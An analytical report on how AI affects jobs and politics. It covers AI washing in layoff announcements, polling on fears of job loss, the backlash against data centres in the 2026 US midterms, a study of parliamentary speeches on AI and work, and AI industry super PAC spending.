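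These are announcements, and some of the jobs will not be cut for years. Procter & Gamble, the household-goods maker, said in November that it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Consumer-products companies announced more job cuts that month than in any other since at least 2012. The cuts attributed to AI were more than 16 times as high as in October. That increase must reflect when a few large employers made their plans public, since AI's capabilities did not grow that much in a month.

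Employers also choose which reason to give for job cuts. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to say that it is becoming more efficient, which also appeals to investors. Blaming AI for cuts that have other causes is known as AI washing. But an employer may also avoid mentioning AI because it could upset the remaining staff or provoke a union. Challenger's categories make this easy, because "restructuring" could describe almost any cut. Employers gave that reason for 20,217 cuts in November 2025 and named AI for 6,280. The count of cuts attributed to AI could therefore be too high or too low.

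Researchers have found signs of AI washing but have not established how common it is. DG Trésor says firms sometimes blame AI for cuts they make for other reasons, but it also attributes some of the first redundancies in finance and information technology to AI. An article in The Globe and Mail notes that Amazon itself described its cuts as a reversal of excessive hiring during the pandemic. AI and earlier overhiring can also contribute to cuts at the same time. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts announced job cuts, said in late 2025 that some industries were correcting their pandemic hiring just as AI arrived, according to Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025).

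A layoff announcement is more credible when the employer can name the work that AI will change. Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast recommend that layoff plans do so, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). An outsider can later check whether a company carried out a plan to automate delivery scheduling, but not whether it kept a promise to become "AI-first". Some of the November announcements were more credible than earlier ones by this standard, because consumer-goods makers and insurers tied the cuts to long-term plans for how people would do the work.

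Some employers have changed their minds about replacing workers with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia apologised and reversed 45 job cuts it had made after introducing an AI system to answer calls. These managers acted on a mistaken belief about the software, as Cory Doctorow would predict. But two cases cannot show how often that happens, and the systems have improved since.

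### Hiring that does not happen

A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose it employs 100 junior analysts, 30 of whom leave or are promoted each year, and it normally hires 30 replacements. If it hires only 18, the team is 12 per cent smaller a year later, but Challenger's count is unchanged.

Most of the adjustment seems to be happening through hiring. An Irish government report found that AI had affected the labour market mainly in this way and not by displacing existing workers, Gizmodo reports. The accounting firm PwC dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026, and its global chairman gave AI as a reason. Outsiders can see those missing jobs because PwC had announced the plan, but most employers never publish how many people they would have hired.

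The Bank of Canada found that people in occupations highly exposed to AI had become more likely to be unemployed since 2019, mainly because those without a job took longer to find one. People in these occupations lost or left jobs about as often as people in less exposed ones. Part of the rise in unemployment came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. Canadian employers were also looking for fewer people in general, with the job vacancy rate falling from 3.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.8 per cent a year later, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab.

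Applicants can't tell why they were turned down. The employer may be using AI, borrowing may have become expensive, or another applicant may have been better. A rejected graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, and one who goes back to university may not be in the labour force. Job advertisements are not a reliable record either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them.

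The same paper also mentions a study that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

### What would separate the two claims

Proof that AI had caused layoffs would not decide between the claims, because Doctorow also expects layoffs. He thinks managers will believe the salesmen. To tell whether AI is replacing workers or employers only believe it can, one has to know whether firms manage without the people they let go. The waiting times in the table are rough judgements.

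| What to watch | If AI replaces workers | If AI is overhyped | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that cut jobs and cited AI | They produce as much and the jobs stay gone | They rehire or bring in contractors | One to two years after each cut |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Employers begin to dismiss them too | They lose jobs no more often than others | One to three years |
| Similar firms with and without AI | Firms with AI need fewer people for the same output | There is little difference | Two to three years |
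| The recovery after a crash | Hiring in exposed jobs lags behind | Hiring in exposed jobs recovers with the rest | Several years |

Procter & Gamble's plan will take longer to check than most, because its deadline is 2030. Checking any such plan also means looking at suppliers and foreign offices, since a job moved to a contractor abroad can look like one lost to software.

Dismissals are a better sign of AI's effect on experienced workers than employment, which can fall simply because employers hired fewer beginners years earlier. People who were 22 in 2023 will be 26 in 2027. If employers in an occupation hired too few of them, it will have fewer experienced workers even if AI never affects anyone over 25. A newspaper could easily report this as AI starting to replace experienced workers.

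Comparing firms with and without AI does not reliably show how AI affects employment, because firms choose whether to adopt it. Those that do may be growing faster or have better managers, and they may take business from the firms they are compared with. Researchers would learn more from cases where something other than a firm's prospects determined who got AI first, such as when a parent company introduced it at some branches before others.

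A crash would make the data harder to interpret. Employers would cut hiring whatever they thought of AI, and young people would suffer most, as they usually do in a recession. Economists could not see whether employers still wanted junior programmers and analysts until hiring picked up again.

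## What voters fear and what they ask for

Economists cannot yet say how many jobs AI has eliminated, but most Americans expect it to lead to fewer jobs. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether AI would lead to more jobs in the United States, fewer jobs or not much difference "over the next 20 years". Of those surveyed, 71 per cent said fewer and 5 per cent said more. Two years earlier, 64 per cent had expected fewer, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*.

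Adults under 30 used to be more hopeful, but the share of them expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in those two years, according to the chart in Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64*. Young people are also the group whose employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind, though the poll doesn't show whether they based their answers on their own job search or on the news.

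General unease about AI did not grow over the same period. In June 2026, 52 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in the summer of 2023. The share had jumped to that level from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. So the expectation of job losses has spread since 2024 among a public that was already uneasy.

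Someone who expects half of office jobs to disappear by 2030 would answer that there will be "fewer jobs" over 20 years, but so would someone who expects a slow decline of 2 or 3 per cent. The answer therefore doesn't show that a person accepts the replacement claim. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,300 adults that Axios and the polling company CivicScience conducted in October 2026. Respondents expected AI to expand the economy but not the number of jobs.

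### The country's jobs and one's own

Americans worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) reported that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but that workers did not expect their own jobs to disappear. A few months earlier, about a third of the workers surveyed for Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025) expected AI to reduce their own opportunities in the long run, about half the share of adults who expected fewer jobs nationally.

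The gap looks much smaller in a poll of 2,511 working-class voters that The New Republic reported on. Working Families Power, a campaign group allied with the left-wing Working Families Party, commissioned the poll. The pollsters defined the working class by income, education, type of work, home ownership and savings, and they interviewed extra people in closely contested districts. Of these voters, 73 per cent were concerned about job losses in the United States and 62 per cent were worried about themselves. But the second question also covered household income and the jobs of "people close to them", so someone who feared only for a relative's job could say yes.

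The answers depend heavily on whose work the pollster asks about, how soon the change would come, and how complete it would be. The table adds results from two other surveys, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, and *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), which covers Denmark, India, Britain and the United States.

| Survey | People asked | What they were judging | Result |
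|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | US adults | Number of jobs in the country over 20 years | 71% expect fewer |
| The New Republic, on the Working Families Power poll | Working-class US voters | Job losses in the country | 73% concerned |
| Same poll | Same voters | Own job, household income or the jobs of people close to them | 62% worried |
| Jacobs, June and July 2026 | Workers in four countries | AI replacing their own job within ten years | 37% think it at least somewhat likely |
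| Pew Research Center, October 2024 | US workers | Their own job opportunities in the long run | About a third expect fewer |
| Sacher and colleagues, October 2026 | US workers | AI able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030 | 5% expect it |

A politician can truthfully say that nearly three-quarters of Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, or that one worker in 20 expects it to be able to do most of their job by the end of the decade. Many people in the first group are worried about other people's jobs rather than their own, so they may support a new law but not be willing to pay much for it.

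Office workers are more worried about their own jobs than other workers are, as measures of exposure to AI would suggest. Across the four countries Jacobs surveyed, 40 per cent of white-collar workers said AI was likely to replace their job, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers. British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, while Danish and Indian workers thought the opposite. In the Indian sample, 77 per cent had a degree, so its results reflect the views of an educated, online minority.

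Few people have lost a job to AI so far. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) cites a poll of 1,250 employed American adults in which about 3 per cent reported such a loss. Another 6 per cent had got jobs that AI created, and 9 per cent had won promotions connected with it. The 3 per cent amounts to fewer than 40 people, and the poll excludes anyone who lost a job and is still looking for one. Even so, most people's expectations about AI must come from something other than having lost a job to it.

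### Doubting AI and fearing it

A pollster could find out how many people share Cory Doctorow's view by asking the same respondents whether AI is overrated and whether it threatens jobs. The closest evidence comes from Sacher and colleagues, who surveyed American adults and Anthropic's own staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. People who doubt that AI can do their job therefore tend to be less afraid of mass unemployment, as one would expect if voters were simply divided between the overhype claim and the replacement claim.

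But that is only a tendency, and a great many people must be exceptions to it. In the same survey, 39 per cent of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, so 61 per cent did not expect it or were unsure. Pew Research Center found 71 per cent expecting fewer jobs. If both samples represent American adults, the two groups have to overlap by at least

71 + 61 − 100 = 32 per cent.

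At least about a third of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but don't expect it to be capable of winning a Nobel Prize by 2030. Doubting that AI will be this capable so soon is a much weaker claim than calling it a con, and some of these people probably just expect it to take longer. But the calculation shows that telling voters AI is less brilliant than its makers believe is not enough to calm them about jobs.

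Other people expect AI to take over their work but are not alarmed. Jacobs asked workers who thought AI would replace their job how they expected the amount of work in their industry to change. About half of those who valued their jobs mainly for purpose, company or status expected AI to increase it, compared with 23 per cent of those who worked mainly for the pay.

For most of the tasks in an earlier Anthropic survey, more than half of Americans wanted to do their own work without AI. They were more willing to use AI for work they thought it did well, but even for research and data analysis, where they rated it most capable, nearly half wanted to use none. According to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*, 64 per cent of the survey's respondents feared job loss and 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make key decisions. Together, Anthropic's two surveys suggest that better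 software could make people both more willing to use AI at work and more afraid of unemployment.

### From fear to demands

Voters who fear job losses could want the government to slow the technology down, prepare workers for other jobs, or give money to those who lose their jobs.

AI regulation in general is popular. In February and March 2026, 65 per cent of the 1,330 respondents in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* said that government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent said too much. Even among Republicans, 53 per cent said too little. The question did not specify what the regulation should be for, so a parent worried about chatbots and a clerk worried about payroll software could have given the same answer.

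The New Republic reports that at least 80 per cent of the working-class voters in the Working Families Power poll wanted government support for retraining people who lose jobs to AI, a rule that companies must give notice before replacing workers, and a tax on companies to help pay for the programmes. They also wanted a share of the gains through higher pay, shorter weeks and better benefits. Sixty per cent supported a pause on building data centres to allow time for study.

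These numbers show that few people object to any of the measures, but not which one they would choose if they could have only one. Respondents also would not have to pay, since the tax would fall on large companies. Surprisingly, only 73 per cent agreed that AI should benefit workers as well as billionaires.

However, academic studies by Busemeyer and Tober and by Kurer and Häusermann found that workers at risk from automation favour compensation, such as unemployment benefits, over retraining. Newer studies by Haslberger and others, Heinrich and Witko, and Kuo and others found that people also want governments to slow or regulate the technology itself.

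The poll and the older research can both be right. Almost anyone will say yes to retraining if they don't have to give up anything else for it, including people who never expect to need it. A 55-year-old whose job is at risk has to consider two years of study, a junior post afterward, and the warning from Senator Sanders's staff that AI may take the new job too. Money would help that worker immediately, and slower change might let them keep their current job until retirement.

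### What money would not replace

Political scientists have found that workers exposed to earlier automation moved towards anti-establishment right-wing parties even where welfare payments were available. Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, suggests that these payments replaced workers' wages but not the other things they got from their jobs. Google DeepMind also supported the survey of 8,234 working-age adults by the polling organisation More in Common.

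The theory fits in one line. Let M be a worker's salary. Let N be the purpose, company and standing the job provides, minus whatever the worker could find of these outside it, converted into money. The guaranteed income T at which the worker would willingly stop is then

T = M + N.

A benefit equal to the salary makes up the whole loss for someone who works only for the pay (N is zero), but leaves someone who loves the work worse off (N is positive).

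To estimate T, Jacobs asked employed respondents whether they would quit their jobs for a hypothetical guaranteed income. The offer began at 60 per cent of their salary and rose in steps of 10 points to 120 per cent. A slight majority had accepted by 80 per cent and about three-quarters by 100 per cent. One in five refused even the highest offer.

Jacobs also sorted workers by what they rated most important in a job. A third put purpose and learning first, 26 per cent pay and benefits, 23 per cent the company of other people, and 17 per cent status. These shares were much the same for rich and poor and for office and manual workers, but they varied by country. Pay came first for 38 per cent of Americans and 19 per cent of Danes.

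Among the workers who put purpose first, 23 per cent refused every offer, compared with 14 per cent of those who put pay first. On average, purpose-driven workers who accepted an offer wanted only about 2 per cent of salary more than pay-driven workers, or nearly 6 per cent more in an estimate that accounts for those who refused. On a salary of $60,000, that is between about $1,100 and $3,500 a year. Status-driven workers asked for the least, and many planned to use the income to start a business or find a better job.

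On this evidence, a benefit that paid people their full salary would satisfy most of them, but it would cost far more than the minimum income that the automation commission recommended in 1966. The survey question was also about leaving work by choice, possibly while others kept working. A translator who gives up work on full pay while colleagues carry on may feel differently from one who learns that nobody needs translators any more, so the survey probably understates how much some people would lose.

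The political results are weaker. Pay-driven workers were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on their country's politics, but pessimism rose faster among the other three groups when workers expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry. Among those who expected severe damage, purpose-driven workers scored 0.98 standard deviations above the average for pessimism and pay-driven workers scored 0.84. In Britain, where Jacobs asked extra questions, workers who expected such damage were also more likely to call the political and economic system "rigged".

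The result depends on which question measures the threat. When Jacobs used workers' expectation that AI would replace their own job, the relationship reversed, and people who felt more threatened were more positive about AI's effect on politics. That expectation also had no clear connection with voting for a right-wing or populist party in any of the four groups. The industry question and the question about politics both ask people to rate AI's effects, so someone with a low opinion of AI will mark it down on both. Jacobs acknowledges this problem and does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

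A candidate offering a basic income should therefore expect some voters to feel that it doesn't address their main concern. But the survey is poor evidence that those voters will turn to populists.

### Why the anger settled on data centres

In the autumn of 2026, the most visible public anger about AI was over data centres. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that "big majorities" of midterm voters opposed having one in their community. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) puts opposition at 76 per cent overall, with 87 per cent among Democrats, 78 per cent among independents and 62 per cent among Republicans. In Annenberg's polls, opposition had grown from 49 per cent early in the year to 61 per cent in the summer, according to *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (Desjardins and Anderson).

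The main concerns people raise about data centres are electricity bills, the environment and quality of life, rather than lost jobs. In a late-October survey of 1,952 registered voters, run for OpenAI by the polling company TrueDot.ai, the leading concern was higher electricity bills, at 23 per cent. Harms from AI and strain on the power grid followed at 15 per cent each, and water use at 13 per cent. Some of those who chose "AI harms" may have had jobs in mind, but they were at most 15 per cent of respondents. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), from the campaigning media group More Perfect Union, cites a Gallup poll from the spring in which 72 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment or quality of life.

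Lundry, who ran an online tracker of the local ballot measures, argues that voters were angry about the cost of living and that data centres were the part of it they could see. A town can vote down a 200-acre site beside a housing estate, which it can't do with grocery prices. About 80 per cent of Americans who have lived in the same home for three years say their electricity bill has risen, so bills were already a grievance. In Texas, 76 per cent of voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bills.

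Opposition also rises as the proposed site gets closer. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly, 40 per cent to 40, on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 per cent opposed them in their state and 65 per cent in their own town. Ballot results also varied with the question. Lundry counted 47 local measures, a few more than Brian Merchant did. The restrictive side averaged 81 per cent when towns simply asked residents whether they wanted data centres, and 51 per cent when the measure was a planning procedure that did not mention them.

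The gap between support for AI and support for data centres is especially clear among supporters of President Trump. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55 per cent of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27 per cent preferred a pause. Only 29 per cent would support a data centre within 10 miles of home.

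Voters have a much clearer target in a data centre than in job losses from AI. A data centre has an address, a developer, a planning meeting and a councillor who votes yes. A rejected graduate seldom knows whether AI was the reason, and no council decides whether an insurer should stop hiring trainees. People with higher electricity bills also vastly outnumber the 3 per cent or so of workers who say they have lost a job to AI. The usual economic defence of a factory, that it brings local jobs, is weaker for a data centre. Desjardins and Anderson note that data centres create some local jobs but fewer than their advocates claim.

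Many opponents of data centres have probably never seen one. In February 2026, voters knew about data centres nationally but were less aware of those under construction in their own communities, according to a Blue Rose Research memo in Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026). In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 per cent voted to overturn four rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Those voters may have wanted to stop the next developer or punish the council. In the TrueDot survey, more people said their vote was affected by politicians who "aren't listening" (28 per cent) than by the data centres themselves (23 per cent).

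It is also easy to exaggerate how much data centres mattered to people's choice of candidate. NBC found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but about 90 per cent said the same of corruption and of the cost of living. In the TrueDot survey, only 3 per cent named data centres as their most important issue.

An experiment by TrueDot helps to explain the gap between 56 and 3. It split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote; 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 per cent reported an influence. Because the two halves were alike, the 24-point difference came from the wording. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably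 prefer the lower number, but the random split makes the comparison sound. Polls that ask people whether they are "concerned" about AI taking jobs probably inflate concern in the same way.

Party loyalty also limited how much opposition to data centres affected votes. CBS News reports that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but Republicans who opposed one still mostly voted Republican.

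In the Working Families Power poll of working-class voters, notice of AI layoffs and retraining were both at least 20 points more popular than a pause on data centre construction, so none of this means that voters care more about data centres than about work. However, a town can block a data centre by refusing to rezone land, but it can't make a bank in another state warn its clerks before replacing them.

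## How political parties have taken up the issue

A national legislature could require every employer to give notice before replacing workers with AI, but legislators seldom discuss AI and work. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, the political scientists Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Only 5,317 of them, or about one in 285, connected AI with work.

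The share of speeches connecting AI or a related technology with work has tripled, though, from 0.19 per cent in 2023 to 0.57 per cent in the first four months of 2026. Over that period, the share of speeches mentioning these technologies rose from 1.06 to 1.70 per cent, and the share of those that connected them with work rose from 18 to 33.8 per cent.

### What members of parliament propose

Chueri and Törnberg first searched the speeches, in each country's languages, for words connected with AI and automation, which left 19,411 speeches. This search could have missed members who described the problem in other words. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each remaining speech in the original language and judged whether it had to do with work. If it did, the model recorded up to two diagnoses (whether the speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity) and up to two responses the speaker wanted.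 The model was not shown the speaker's party.

The four possible responses were enablement, regulation and restriction, training, and compensation. Enablement means speeding up the use of AI with public investment, infrastructure or help for firms. Regulation and restriction ranges from giving workers a say over workplace software to banning some uses of AI. Compensation covers unemployment insurance, basic income and shorter working hours.

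To check the model, one person coded 538 speeches by hand, and their labels matched the model's 97.8 per cent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. A second person coded 190 difficult speeches picked by Chueri and Törnberg, and agreement fell to 85.8 per cent. The model's labels for responses scored 0.88 in the first check and 0.83 in the second, where 1 means identical labels. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing large groups of speeches, but less reassuring for a rare category.

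Enablement made up 55.2 per cent of responses, regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent and compensation 2.3 per cent. Even if the model had missed two out of every three calls for compensation, that category would still have been by far the smallest. In more than three years, members of 33 parliaments proposed compensation about 125 times. Nearly two-thirds of those proposals were for income support and the rest for shorter hours.

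Politicians mention retraining far more often than compensation, though workers at risk from automation tend to prefer compensation. The definition of compensation explains a little of the difference, because Chueri and Törnberg count a tax on robots as regulation, even though a government could spend the money on benefits. A country with generous unemployment insurance also has less reason to debate a new benefit for people who lose their jobs to AI, because the existing one would already pay them. Chueri and Törnberg do not call the mismatch with workers' preferences a failure of representation, since the surveys of voters come from other countries and years.

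Regulation has less to do with employment than its 21.8 per cent suggests. In a rougher analysis, which sorted summaries of the speeches by topic, 36 per cent of the regulation category concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media. Another 24 per cent concerned rules that would leave room for innovation, which an AI company might welcome. Only 27 per cent concerned protecting workers from displacement, so that topic made up about

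0.218 × 0.27 ≈ 0.06, or 6 per cent, of all responses.

Job displacement was still the main worry, accounting for 53 per cent of what speakers said about AI as a threat, far ahead of surveillance and control at work. Legislators who worry about job losses evidently find it easier to describe the danger than to say what the law should do about it.

### A threat on the left, an opportunity on the right

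Politicians in some countries are gloomier about AI than in others. Speakers in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy talked more of threats, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany talked mostly of opportunities. A simple average could therefore mistake a national mood for the view of whichever parties are large in that country. To separate the two, Chueri and Törnberg estimated

log-odds of a diagnosis or response = baseline + year + party family + country + individual party.

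The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a speech contains a feature such as a threat. The party-family term shows how party families, such as greens and conservatives, differ after accounting for the year, the country and each party's habits.

| Party family | Diagnosis | Leading response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulation and restriction |
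| Greens | Threat more often than opportunity | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives and radical right | Opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of speeches, threat in about a third | Enablement |

The percentages leave out speeches with no clear diagnosis, and a speech that mentions both a threat and an opportunity counts towards both.

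Social democrats take two different positions on AI rather than a single moderate one. In some speeches they describe it as a danger to workers and call for regulation, while in others they describe it as a way to modernise the economy and call for investment. These parties grew out of organised labour, but they now also depend on middle-class voters in secure jobs and want to protect their reputation for competent government.

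Radical-right members of parliament rarely warn workers about AI. They talk about it much as conservatives do, in terms of national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries. This is surprising because workers exposed to earlier automation have tended to move towards radical-right parties, so a politician could expect to gain from such warnings. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that parties fit a new issue into the language they already use, and workplace regulation has never been part of the radical right's. That could change if job losses became visible, because blaming foreign technology firms for taking jobs would fit the radical right's existing language.

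Parties in government were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour enablement, even when Chueri and Törnberg compared parties within the same family. Ministers have to answer for growth and run the public services that are buying AI. The comparison cannot show that taking office changes a party's position, and the gap between government and opposition is smaller than the gap between left and right.

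The study has other limits. It covers speeches rather than legislation, and its 33 parliaments are those with usable records, not a random sample. The coding also had no category for politicians who consider AI overrated. Someone who called AI a bubble would be counted only if they also described a threat or an opportunity, so the study cannot be used to estimate how widespread the overhype claim is among legislators. It also covers only lower houses, which excludes US Senate speeches by Bernie Sanders and others.

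### Leicht's prediction about the American parties

The study ends in April 2026, when the American midterm campaign had barely begun. Anton Leicht wrote *AI & Jobs* soon after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. He thought either party could still come out for or against AI, but he expected Democrats to adopt a "jobs-based anti-AI, anti-big-tech message" that Republicans would find hard to copy.

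Many Democrats already campaigned against large corporations and for the dignity of work, so AI gave them another example to use. Republicans can often answer such attacks by claiming to be the real friends of blue-collar workers. Leicht thought that answer would be unconvincing on AI after President Trump's administration had appeared in public with so many technology executives.

Republicans also had two reasons not to turn against AI themselves. First, their coalition included technology investors who donate money and populists who distrust those investors, and attacking the industry would set the two groups against each other. Second, they were in power while AI spread, and they had encouraged the building of data centres. Leicht expected them to gain little by complaining about AI, just as a party that presides over high inflation gains little by complaining about prices.

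He also argued that AI seemed to threaten office jobs more than manual ones, and junior jobs most of all. Young people in cities, who tend to vote Democratic, hold many of those jobs. Republicans could therefore treat the losses as somebody else's problem, and perhaps promise blue-collar jobs building AI infrastructure.

Leicht said nobody knew how this would turn out. He also warned people who wanted AI regulation not to count on unemployment leading to it, because a party can promise to protect jobs without regulating AI. He thought few of the measures against AI that Democrats might offer to worried workers would be effective.

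By November 2026, the parties had largely taken the sides he expected. But the Democrats' main subject was data centres, not jobs.

### What Democrats campaigned on

Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Most of the ratings did not divide neatly by party, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

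Possible Democratic presidential candidates also talked more about technology. The research firm Upswing examined nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 21 Democrats named as contenders for 2028. *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that the contenders' mentions of technology almost quadrupled on X and almost tripled in press releases between January and mid-October 2026. Technology became the second most common topic in the releases, after jobs and the economy.

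The count shows that ambitious Democrats saw an advantage in talking about technology, but it is poor evidence that they were talking about job loss. It covers all technology issues, and the most frequent were data centres and banning phones in schools. Some statements about AI and employment may have been categorised under "jobs and the economy" instead. Reset Tech, a group that campaigns for regulation of technology, commissioned the research.

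The same pattern appeared in the states. In Texas, James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, proposed ending a sales-tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) recounts how Abdul El-Sayed, who also won in Michigan, linked data centres to the cost of living.

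Many of the places fighting data centres are rural, because data centres need cheap land. A Texas organiser told Ruddock that "data centers felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down", because people there had watched the state close schools while it gave tax breaks to technology companies. Opposition to data centres gave Democrats something to say to voters who had little reason to worry about the careers of junior programmers. Leicht had not anticipated this. He expected Democrats to speak for worried office workers in cities, which would have let rural Republicans ignore the issue.

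### Moratorium laws and bills

The most ambitious Democratic proposal was a bill to temporarily ban new AI data centres across the country. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026, a few months after Sanders's staff published their estimate of 97 million lost jobs.

At the end of October, New York was the only state to have passed a moratorium on data center construction, according to Mills and Curi, although legislators had proposed bans in both Democratic-run and Republican-run states. More states may follow, as the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have both called for a moratorium. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had urged the outgoing governor to halt construction until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. In Ohio, 71 per cent of people supported a temporary ban in an October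 poll by Bowling Green State University, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

A moratorium appeals to parties partly because they can support it without deciding between the overhype claim and the replacement claim. Someone who expects a crash will be glad that the county has not given tax breaks to a building that may end up empty. Someone who expects mass unemployment will hope that fewer data centres mean slower automation. A voter with no opinion about AI may just want a lower electricity bill.

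Politicians have also begun to make proposals based on the overhype claim. House Democrats drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the bubble bursts. They can support it alongside Sanders's warning of mass job loss because the companies are at fault in both accounts. But the resolution would not help people who lost their jobs in a crash, nor would the moratorium help those already replaced by existing software.

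### Republicans who broke ranks

Leicht was mostly right that Republicans would struggle to turn against AI. Husted, the clearest case, had welcomed data centres as Ohio's lieutenant governor. Once public opinion changed, he sponsored a bill to keep households and small businesses from paying for data centres' grid upgrades. By late October, groups sceptical of AI had still spent more against him than against any other candidate, and he lost.

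Some Republicans dissented despite Trump's enthusiasm for the AI industry. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida was among the loudest supporters of state regulation. In November 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed requiring large companies to report the jobs they cut because of AI. Their bill addressed job loss more directly than most of what Democrats campaigned on a year later.

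Republicans had also split over whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and even its chief sponsor, the Republican Ted Cruz, voted against it. Nearly every Republican senator has therefore voted to let states regulate AI, while many House Republicans have to explain why they voted for a bill that would have prevented it.

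### An advertising test in four districts

Democrats tried to use those House votes. Five days before the election, a group called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of advertisements against four Republican incumbents who had voted for the budget bill: Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani in Arizona, Rob Bresnahan in Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett in Michigan (Curi, 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*).

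The group had commissioned polls in all four districts. Voters there were more concerned about attempts to block state AI rules than about data centres, and they trusted Democrats more than Republicans, by 7 to 10 points, to hold AI executives accountable. The advertisements therefore attacked the vote on state rules and did not warn about job loss. Voters who hear that a congressman tried to stop their state from regulating AI can think of whichever danger worries them most.

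At least three of the four incumbents lost, but it is unclear whether the campaign contributed, because it had no comparison group and each loss has another plausible explanation. Van Orden's opponent had run against him two years earlier and campaigned on unions and health care, according to the Associated Press's *Democrat Rebecca Cooke wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Ciscomani's opponent was a retired Marine drill instructor and the daughter of farmworkers, who relied heavily on her life story. Their district often changes hands, according to the Associated Press's *Democrat JoAnna Mendoza wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Bresnahan had campaigned against stock trading by members of Congress and then made about 600 trades himself, which his opponent used against him, according to Raw Story's *Dem flips Trump district blue* (2026).

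The advertisements also ran late, after many people had probably voted. The group chose competitive seats in a year when Republicans were losing many of those, so the results don't show whether the advertisements worked. To learn that, the group would have had to choose districts or television markets at random and compare their results with those of similar places that saw no advertisements.

### What the super PACs spent and won

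AI companies and their investors tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that these committees spent $79 million on 68 congressional races.

Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Its largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money does not go to elections, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself. Each network has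 one arm supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans. The networks disagree more about safety rules and who should write them than about jobs.

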